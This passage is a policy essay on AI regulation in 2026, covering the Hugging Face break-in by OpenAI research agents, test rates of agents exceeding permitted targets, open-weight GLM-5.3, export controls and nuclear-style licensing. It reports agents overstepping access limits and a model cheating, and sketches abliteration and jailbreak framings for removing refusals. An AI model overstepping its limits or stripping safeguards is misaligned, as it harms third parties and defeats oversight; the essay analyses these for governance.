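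This result seems to confirm that more capable models are more dangerous, though it combines how often a model tries such an attack with how often it succeeds. OpenAI got the opposite ranking in a test it designed after the Hugging Face attack. When models faced difficult or impossible tasks without the usual safeguards, Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI had worked on Astra's behaviour in the meantime, so the newer model could be both more capable and better behaved. It could also have learned to avoid the kind of mistake OpenAI knew about while still making others, a possibility that AISI's result makes hard to dismiss.

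The instructions and surrounding software also greatly affected how often models overstepped their limits. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. In another set of simulations, described by MindStudio, Astra overstepped its limits in 60 of 499 runs, but in 2 of 500 after the testers made the rules more explicit.

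| What changed | Unsanctioned behaviour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model, in AISI's July tests | Mythos 5 in 21% of runs, Sol in 3%, five others in none | Later agents used what earlier ones left behind |
| Model, in AISI's simulation | Sol 6.3%, Astra 29.2% | Combines attempts with success |
| Model, in OpenAI's simulation | Sol 48%, Astra 0% | The developer designed the test around a known failure |
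| Instructions and software, in OpenAI's tests | Can fall more than 100-fold | Preliminary, and OpenAI sells the safer set-up |
| Wording of the rules, for Astra | From 12% to 0.4% | Simulation only |

A better experiment would run an older and a newer model in both a faulty and a sound set-up, with the same instructions and computing budget and a fresh environment each time. It would count attempts separately from successes. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

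The existing evidence tentatively suggests that both the research model's ability and the faulty set-up were necessary for the intrusion, as proponents of the system view would expect. The model would probably not have reached Hugging Face from a well-secured environment with someone watching. A much weaker model in OpenAI's actual environment might have tried to cheat, but it would probably have failed to break out, because the agents had to find and exploit flaws that nobody knew about.

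The capability view is still right that whether a set-up is sound depends on what the model can do. AISI says it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It has not shown that those earlier tests were free of incidents, and is now checking them. But if the same set-up was adequate for one model and dangerous for the next, nobody can say whether a laboratory is secure without first estimating how capable the model inside it is.

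### Rules for the period before release

A law that applies only when a company sells a model would not have covered OpenAI's research model. Rules for high-risk uses would not have applied either, because nobody intended the model to attack Hugging Face. Criminal law also fits poorly, because computer intrusion offences usually require intent, which no person seems to have had. The victims can sue, but only after they have been harmed.

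Developers' capability thresholds can also leave a gap in safeguard requirements. OpenAI had not yet placed any model at its Critical level when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so its requirement for safeguards during development did not apply.

Rules on internal use would cover this stage. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to address such use in their safety frameworks. A stricter law could require them to contain and monitor any agent they run without its normal safeguards, and to stop a run as soon as an agent gains access it should not have. If OpenAI had followed such a rule on 27 June, it would have stopped the run two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It would still have had to fix the underlying weaknesses before starting another run.

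Incident reporting would have helped less, but it might have given Hugging Face some warning. OpenAI discovered the compromise of its internal system on 5 July. A law with the 72-hour reporting deadline in SB 1047 would have required a report by 8 July, three days before agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials might not have read it in time, or guessed who was in danger. The law would have to cover near misses, because a duty to report only harm to outsiders would not have applied until much later.

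Reports also need independent checks. According to The Decoder, METR called after the attack for independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents had tried to deceive people and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. METR's own investigation shows why investigators' access should not depend on a company's goodwill. OpenAI was unusually open, but it chose the dates, excluded its security measures and its response from the inquiry, and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the draft.

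Inspectors can look for weaknesses before an accident happens. Wiblin describes an exercise in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining how a malicious Claude could start running copies of itself without permission. Such an exercise tests the company's defences as well as the model.

If a law forbade all tests without safeguards, developers would know less about what their models could do and would have to guess which protections they needed. AISI has taken a more moderate approach and now requires its researchers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. A law could do the same, but it would need to cover outside testers as well as developers. AISI did not build Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so duties on developers alone would not have covered its 122 runs.

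## Open-weight models: when the developer no longer controls use

Officials can list the companies and institutes that test frontier models, but nobody can identify everyone who has downloaded an open-weight one. On 25 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) published the weights of GLM-5.3. In one of Anthropic's tests, it wrote almost as many working exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public 20 weeks earlier.

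With Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Astra, companies and officials ended up controlling which customers had access and what safeguards applied, rather than the weights. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of that control, so it has to make nearly all its safety decisions before release.

### What a developer gives up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to close accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but anyone with the weights can undo that training.

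One way to remove a model's refusals is called abliteration. The basic method is to compare the model's internal activity when it refuses a request with its activity when it answers one, find the pattern that accompanies refusal, and edit the weights to suppress it. Anthropic tried this on GLM-5.3. According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, it took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost about $4,400, so eight processors could finish the job in less than 12 days. On three standard sets of harmful requests, the altered model refused about 3%, 2% and 12%. It did as well as the original on science questions, and its score on some hacking tests fell by a few per cent.

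Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards, because others can download the result. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face finds more than 8,000 models. People can also remove safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for another purpose, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

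A licence offers little protection. Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence forbade military use. In the formula for added harm, publishing the weights raises the share of attempts that get past safeguards to nearly 100% for anyone willing to look for an altered copy. The developer can still filter its own hosted service and decide what to publish next, but it can't lower that share for copies already in circulation.

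### How far behind the open models are

AISI measured the lag by matching each open model to the closed model that performed most like it and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, trailed by four months on 70 short hacking tasks and by almost seven on a simulated company network. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, trailed by five months on the short tasks. On the network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had never been the best model at hacking. AISI's headline estimate is that open models lag by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

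The open models were also much cheaper. At list prices, one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart to AISI, independently judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI wrote. Neither AISI nor CAISI sells models, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry.

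GLM-5.2 had few working safeguards even before anyone altered it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. SaferAI does not sell a competing model, but it does advocate for stronger precautions. The result shows what a careless or unskilled user would get by default. It matters less for a determined attacker, who could also remove the refusals from a more cautious open model.

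AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 soon provided some evidence that they could. Z.ai made it solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 further, partly on finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the newsletter of Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model's score on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Google's Chrome browser, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

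Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model can build complete exploits without human help and that its weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the main result. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. On another 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

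Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and uses the report to justify its decision to withhold Mythos Preview. It found that attackers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude. But ITmedia points out that the 100% applies only to the copy whose weights Anthropic had altered. The model as Z.ai shipped it took on harmful work 64% of the time when testers pretended to be running a security exercise, and 92% of the time when they supplied part of its reasoning.

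Outside checks support the central claim that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at hacking for an open model, though they don't confirm every number. CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September, before Anthropic's, and Fasano and colleagues say it rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular also saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, break its instructions.

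"As good as Mythos Preview" still means as good as the best model of April, and it doesn't describe open models in general. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, ties with GLM-5.3 on a broad index of useful work. But when US and UK government testers tried Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, it completed no full exploits, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which ends by urging developers to keep publishing, cites this result as a sign that the alarm may be exaggerated. The result is a better argument against treating all open-weight models alike, because a threshold based on general ability would put Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in the same category, although only GLM-5.3 had shown that it could do what officials were worried about.

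### The case for publishing weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. In the passages CBS News quotes, they accept that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. Many signatories would profit from wide use of open models. Nvidia sells chips that run them, and Google and Microsoft rent out computers to run them on.

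When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it needed to take apart the attackers' code. The safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, wrongly flagged this work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A company that runs a model on its own machines also doesn't have to send evidence of a break-in to an outside provider.

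Developers of closed models could fix part of this problem by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic has done through its access levels since October. But a small company may not think to apply until it is attacked. The episode is stronger evidence for publishing models like GLM-5.2 than more dangerous ones, since a model some months behind the frontier was good enough.

The second argument concerns power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers restrictions on open models a greater danger at present than the models, partly because open models make it harder for a government to cut people off from information and services. (Its article wrongly blames Claude for the attack on Hugging Face.) The June export order had made this worry concrete. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron of France warned at the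 G7 summit that the United States would harm its own AI companies if it could "turn off the switch" overnight. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order and, according to Lawfare, advertised it as a model that any business could download and run across borders. No government can switch off a downloaded copy. This reassures foreign users, such as a hospital in Lyon, but it also means that nobody can recall the model.

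Supporters of openness also ask critics to show that an open model adds risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues stated this demand most carefully in 2024, with their test of marginal risk. Whether GLM-5.3 adds risk depends on the model it is compared with. It is far better at writing exploits than GLM-5.2, the open model it replaced. But it may add little for an expert compared with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was already selling, because AISI's researchers had needed only six hours to get around GPT-5.5's safeguards.

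It adds more for everyone else. An attacker who gets past a closed model's safeguards may lose the account, and the company can fix the flaw, but an altered copy of GLM-5.3 will keep answering. The marginal risk of open weights therefore grows as closed developers improve their safeguards, even if the open model doesn't change.

The test doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would put it on the developer, which should publish weights only when there is credible evidence that it can mitigate the risks. They accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open model, but argue that this does not show such models are safe. One point in their favour is that a company can publish weights later but can't take them back once they are out. Waiting has drawbacks too, though. If one government and two or three companies control access to the best models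 for several years, that control may also be hard to reverse.

Anthropic did not sign the July letter. A few days later, according to CBS News, Dario Amodei replied in a blog post that openness was at least as likely to hinder work on safeguards as to help it. His objection is much narrower than a call to ban open models. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders.

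Amodei is probably right about any one published model, since a researcher who invents a better safeguard cannot install it on other people's copies, and those people can remove it anyway. But researchers can use what they learn from open weights to protect later models, including closed ones. AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights.

### Whom the law can still reach

People who hold the application view can still rely on criminal law after a model's weights are published, since breaking into a computer is a crime whatever software the intruder used. But publication changes how investigators learn of misuse. Anthropic discovered the biology research it disclosed in September because the requests passed through its servers. If the same scientists had used a downloaded model, no company would have had a record of their questions, and in such cases the police would usually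 have to begin their investigation after harm was done.

The law can also regulate hosts, the companies that run open models for customers. Hosts can check identities, filter requests and keep records much as a closed developer does. Such a rule would cover many people. The National Law Review estimates that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop, so a teenager will have to rent a machine. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service can buy its own. Sites that distribute weights could also take down abliterated copies, although that only makes them harder to find.

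Chips are harder to copy than weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still be useful after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The R Street Institute thinks those chokepoints have to be physical, because officials can track a shipment of chips by serial number but not a file. The 2025 US control on model weights exempted published weights.

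Chip controls are most useful against models that have not been trained yet, since training usually takes far more computing than running the finished model. GLM-5.3 does not fit this pattern well, because Z.ai reached the model's new level of capability by fine-tuning a model it already had. Removing the safeguards took so little computing that no chip control could plausibly prevent it. An article in Just Security similarly concludes that, in the wider contest, export controls can gain time but are unlikely to succeed once open weights have spread AI development around the world.

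That leaves publication, which is where the capability view would apply the rule. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers would still publish most models openly. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only verified researchers could download it, as with medical databases such as UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

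Under the proposal, a model would be released in steps, each of which can wait for evidence from the one before. The weak point is the verified download, since one careless or dishonest researcher could make the weights public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. The sandbox is safer, but it doesn't give people the independence they want from open weights. Özcan and colleagues also hope for safeguards that resist tampering, or for ways to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, though they describe both as early-stage.

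Z.ai tried a brief version of this. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. It planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks, but noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that it published them three days early. The company evidently accepted that the model's hacking ability was a reason to wait, but outsiders could not check whether the later steps depended on what the partners found.

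A compulsory version would face two legal problems. In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights might restrict speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

The larger problem is jurisdiction. No American or European law can stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model's weights, though the Chinese government could. It reportedly discussed export limits with companies including Zhipu in July, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. By October there was a formal proposal for new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads it as a warning that Beijing can cut off the supply, not as a decision to do so.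 American officials could punish businesses that use Chinese models, and the US treasury secretary has suggested sanctions over claims that Chinese companies copied American models, but such measures would mostly affect people who obey the law.

### What a few months are worth

A developer that cannot stop others from publishing a similar model gains only time by withholding its own. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Defenders had 20 weeks to prepare between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with giving them a head start.

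The value of a delay depends on how fast people repair software. Anthropic's dashboard for open-source projects listed 97 patched flaws on 22 May and 629 on 2 November, an average of just over three a day. At that rate, 20 weeks of delay would allow about 450 repairs, and the two weeks Z.ai originally planned would allow about 45. Repairing the 4,458 reported flaws that were still open in November would take almost four years. These estimates are rough because the dashboard's counts are imperfect and maintainers may get faster.

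The average also hides large differences. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in Firefox in one month, so 20 weeks was very valuable to it and to Firefox users. The same delay did much less for a project with two volunteers and a long queue of reports, or for a hospital that had not yet installed a patch from the previous year. Defenders outside Project Glasswing had no access to a comparable model for part of that time.

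Delay is therefore most useful when the developer uses it to give the model, and money for repairs, to as many defenders as it can vet. Doubling the monthly number of repairs would protect as much software as doubling the delay. Faster repair is also more dependable, because another company can end the delay at any time by publishing its own model's weights, but that would not undo the repairs.

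## Proposals to control AI models like nuclear material

Some officials, executives and campaigners want to control AI models much as governments control nuclear material, with licences, hazard levels and resident inspectors. Anthropic gained defenders about 20 weeks by withholding Claude Mythos Preview, but governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for far longer. Eight decades after the first bomb, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make and fairly easy to track.

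Whether nuclear-style controls would work for AI models depends on how closely the models resemble uranium. Like AI, uranium has civilian and military uses that are hard to separate, since most of the work of enriching it to bomb grade is already done by the time it is ordinary reactor fuel. But models are much easier to copy than uranium and much more useful to defenders.

### Chips, capabilities and arms races

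CIA director John Ratcliffe told a conference in Washington on 30 June 2026 that it would be "not misplaced" to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. The Commerce Department withdrew its export order against Anthropic the same day. Ratcliffe was talking about what the models can do, which is consistent with the capability view. His comparison does not fit how the technology is distributed, since the conference's host, Amazon's cloud business, announced $1 billion in credits for US intelligence agencies at the same event.

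Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that countries would sabotage any rival's bid to dominate the world through AI, and that this threat could deter such bids much as fear of retaliation deters a nuclear attack. They also wanted governments to track advanced chips as they do fissile material.

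The technology consultant Shelly Palmer wrote of "weapons-grade AI" in September 2026. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal from November, applies the adjective to a contractor's duties rather than a model's power. It calls for "weapons-grade accountability" for AI in high-risk military and intelligence missions.

Each comparison supports a different law. If chips are the equivalent of bomb material, officials should control chip sales and don't need to restrict finished chatbots. Models themselves need to be tested and restricted, including those built domestically, if the danger lies in their capabilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about other governments, which a domestic licence would not restrain.

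Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the comparison between chips and atomic bombs "stupid". He told a Stanford class that a billion people have Nvidia processors and that he recommends them to his family, but that he doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anyone. His argument holds for a single processor, but Amodei worries about one government having very large numbers of them. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article said a single processor is more like 0.001% of a bomb factory. Quantity matters for uranium too, since a few grams aren't enough to make a bomb.

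Both men have money at stake. Nvidia loses sales when Washington restricts exports to China, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips. Huang's position in Congress weakened in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for tighter chip controls after he admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The scandal is a reason to check where the chips go, but it is not evidence for or against comparing them to nuclear weapons.

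### How much of a bomb is in reactor fuel

The word "weapons-grade" suggests a clean division between civilian and military uranium, but an enrichment plant makes both by the same process. It takes in natural uranium, of which about 0.711% is uranium-235, and splits it into a product with a larger share and waste with a smaller one. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

**separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))**

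F, P and W are the kilograms of feed, product and waste, and f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in each. V is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction.

Suppose the waste contains 0.25% uranium-235. To make 1 kg of uranium at 90%, the plant needs (0.9 − 0.0025) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.0025), or about 194.7 kg of natural uranium. V is 1.76 for the product, 5.96 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed, so the work is 1.76 + 193.7 × 5.96 − 194.7 × 4.87, or about 208 units. The table shows what happens if the plant stops at 4% to make reactor fuel on the way to 90%.

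| Step | Uranium in | Product | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium to 4% | 194.7 kg | 23.9 kg | 140 units |
| 4% to 90% | 23.9 kg | 1 kg | 68 units |
| Both steps | 194.7 kg | 1 kg | 208 units |

Two-thirds of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it is ordinary reactor fuel, because most of the unwanted uranium-238 is already gone. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Fuel enriched to 4% has 24, and weapons-grade uranium has one for every nine atoms of uranium-235.

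Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 91% of the work needed to reach 90%, or weapons grade. US regulators therefore classify uranium as highly enriched starting at 20%, and international inspectors also track civilian fuel.

Governments control the uranium used in power stations, which has already undergone two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. The fact that banks and law firms use the same AI models for harmless work is therefore a weak objection to the phrase "weapons-grade AI".

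The remaining third of the enrichment work matters more. No quantity of 4% uranium will make a bomb, and enriching it further requires an industrial plant. Anyone who knows the starting material can also calculate how much work is left. An AI model can need little further work to become dangerous, and nobody knows in advance how little. Z.ai brought GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview in exploit tests by fine-tuning a model it had already published. Mythos Preview itself got further in a simulated attack when testers gave it more computing time.

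### Where models differ from uranium

Inspectors can account for uranium because nobody can copy it. If a plant takes in 194.7 kg and ships 1 kg, inspectors should be able to find the other 193.7 kg, and a shortfall is a reason for alarm. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Geopolitical Monitor makes a similar contrast between nuclear supply chains, which officials can follow, and code, which is difficult to contain once it gets out. Chips are closer to uranium in this respect, so Amodei's comparison is a better guide to export controls than Ratcliffe's.

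Uranium has few uses, mainly in power stations, naval reactors, medical isotope production, and bombs. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee single out generality as the difference between frontier AI and conventional tools. Geopolitical Monitor adds that a small, specialised group works with nuclear technology, while almost everybody uses AI. These differences make AI harder to control but don't show that control is unnecessary, and the MPs list a "power to stop" among the gaps in British rules.

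Nuclear tests are hard to hide because seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion, but a company can test a model's hacking ability on its own servers without outsiders noticing. Official tests can be just as hard to see. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the US government had kept its testing framework confidential since completing it in August. Neither officials nor companies have to publish the results, or even say whether a company took part. An international agreement on AI would need inspectors inside data centres or some technical substitute.

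The comparison is weakest on defence. Nuclear weapons mainly protect their owner by threatening retaliation, but a model that finds a flaw in a browser can also help to repair it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI could give defenders an advantage that may not last. On that argument, safety improves when thousands of hospitals and software companies get strong models quickly, a policy nobody would recommend for nuclear weapons. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the models, but Mozilla's repairs to Firefox are good evidence for the same claim.

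The nuclear comparison is harder to dismiss in biology. A model may help design a treatment, but people still have to test, manufacture and administer it, which takes much longer than installing a software patch.

Unlike uranium, models can also act. OpenAI points out that nobody instructed its agents to target Hugging Face. By contrast, in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the model was doing what its user wanted. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and described it as the first that AI had carried out largely on its own. Guards at a uranium store watch for thieves and dishonest employees. A developer also has to watch the model, so rules copied from nuclear security would not address one of the main dangers of 2026.

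### A 90% line for models

Developers have already written something like uranium grades for their own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from twelve companies, which set thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risk and require new precautions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a different set of thresholds from OpenAI's. Chemists agree on what 90% uranium-235 means, but two developers can disagree on whether the same model has crossed a threshold.

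Deciding where to set a threshold is also difficult. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Anthropic kept a list of specific abilities that would lead it to add protections, but shared the list only with selected organisations.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more open about its criteria. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Because "net new" brings marginal risk into the criteria, the same model could in principle get a different grade in a world with better search engines. The enrichment level of uranium, by contrast, does not depend on what other countries have. The 2025 version does not track nuclear danger but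 lists it as a topic for further research.

Gupta and Reddie come closest to asking how much more work a model would need before it could do serious harm. Their definition of weaponisation covers models that could do such harm after only "trivial modification", as well as those that already can. A crop-monitoring model would not count if it needed substantial retraining to recognise military targets. Their concern with effects comes from the law of armed conflict, which requires states to review a new weapon's foreseeable use as well as its construction. The definition can also cover small systems that no test of general ability would flag. They cite a Chinese-made dataset for training software to identify radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. "Trivial" is hard to define because it depends on who is modifying the model. Z.ai's fine-tuning of GLM-5.2 was cheap by the standards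 of a large developer but well beyond the means of most criminals.

Officials would need a test whatever the definition. Suppose a model meets the threshold if it takes over a simulated network in at least half of its attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would still meet the threshold by luck in about 37% of ten-attempt tests, the length AISI used in 2026. With 100 attempts, it would do so in about 3% of tests. That error is fairly easy to reduce by running more attempts. Officials would still have to specify the tools, the computing budget and the target's defences, and each choice would change whether some models met the threshold.

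In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) asks officials to publish at least the operational thresholds that trigger a review. She wants a "bit-length equivalent for AI", referring to the key lengths that export rules once used to decide which encryption products needed a licence. Officials could keep the detailed tests secret and publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether the rules applied to them. Capability is harder to check than key length, which anyone could read in a product's specification, because a developer has to run a model to learn how well it hacks. Still, if officials had published the threshold, Anthropic would not have first learned of it on a Friday afternoon.

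Anthropic's own draft bill would let the government block a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. These thresholds are easy to understand but hard to apply, because officials would have to forecast the harm, and two honest experts could differ by a factor of a hundred about what a model is likely to do. The law firm notes that none of the incidents that leading developers have disclosed came near the thresholds. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have met them beforehand, the thresholds may be too high to prevent much harm.

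The 20% line for uranium enrichment is probably a better pattern for AI law than the 90% line. Crossing it means that so little work remains to make a weapon that officials should already be watching, even if nobody has one yet. A published threshold score on a test could serve the same purpose for models if reaching it led to closer examination and stronger protection, and if nobody took a lower score as proof of safety. Semafor's *View* questions whether anyone can certify a model as safe at all, because safety testing depends on experience of past mistakes and the technology is too new for there to be much.

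### Licences for users and developers

Palmer proposes requiring a license to use the most capable models. OpenAI accepted something close to this in June, when it let the US government vet partners for GPT-5.6 one by one. Critics cited by The Straits Times called the administration's orders at the time "a de facto licensing scheme".

Licensing users makes sense on the system view because it takes account of who has the model. The main difficulty is the number of users. In an invented example, a million people apply for a licence and 100 of them intend serious harm. If officials refuse 90 of those 100 and wrongly refuse 2% of everyone else, they admit 10 dangerous people and turn away about 20,000 legitimate users. That result may be acceptable for a function that can disable a power grid, but it is clearly not for help with a spreadsheet. A licence would therefore have to cover particular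 functions of a model, as Anthropic's access levels for security professionals already do.

Governments could instead license developers, as they license the operators of nuclear plants. Ball considers this a mistake because he thinks the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body, and that both the AI industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. The first objection is weaker against a regulator that deals only with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The objection about political pressure applies to any agency with power over an industry this rich, and the secret and sudden export order of June gives it some support.

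A key difference between the proposals is who bears the burden of proof. Under a licence, the developer must satisfy officials before it releases a model, so a model is not released if the evidence is unclear. Under Anthropic's bill, the Commerce Department would instead have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. That would protect a company from a repeat of June 2026, which is presumably part of the bill's appeal to Anthropic, but it would also leave the public exposed during the litigation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws.

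None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. He prefers "self-policing" under the voluntary accord that six technology executives signed with him in September.

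### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is the most direct attempt to copy nuclear regulation. It claims to draw on decades of national security expertise but doesn't name its writers, so readers can't check whose expertise it is. It proposes that standards officials, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on hazard levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would have its own compulsory safeguards. Officials would check the levels against real incidents.

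The idea has a precedent inside the industry. An earlier edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Anthropic as saying it modelled its safety levels loosely on biosafety levels, the US standards for handling dangerous organisms. The new proposal would take the choice of levels away from the companies.

The proposal bases its scale on nuclear categories and biosafety levels. By its own description, the nuclear categories apply to facilities and not to uranium as such. Biosafety levels describe how a laboratory must work, and the same organism can require more or less protection depending on what researchers do with it. Yet the proposal summarises its scale as stronger protections for riskier models. A scale that closely followed these precedents would grade a model together with its tools, its safeguards and the place where it runs. Mythos 5 with internet access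 and no filters would then get a higher level than the same weights in a sealed test environment. Such a rule would apply to the whole system, and it would have covered AISI's runs in July as well as the developers' own.

The second part of the proposal would put teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most capable models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while a model was still being built. The proposal cites the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon officials who work inside arms factories. It would limit the examiners to national security, with no say over what a chatbot may discuss or how a company runs its business.

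Resident examiners would address a weakness that the Hugging Face attack exposed. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs on 27 June and 5 July but carried on. An on-site examiner might have insisted that they stop, if the law gave examiners that power and the examiner understood the signs. But examiners who work beside the same engineers for years can come to share their assumptions, a familiar problem in bank supervision.

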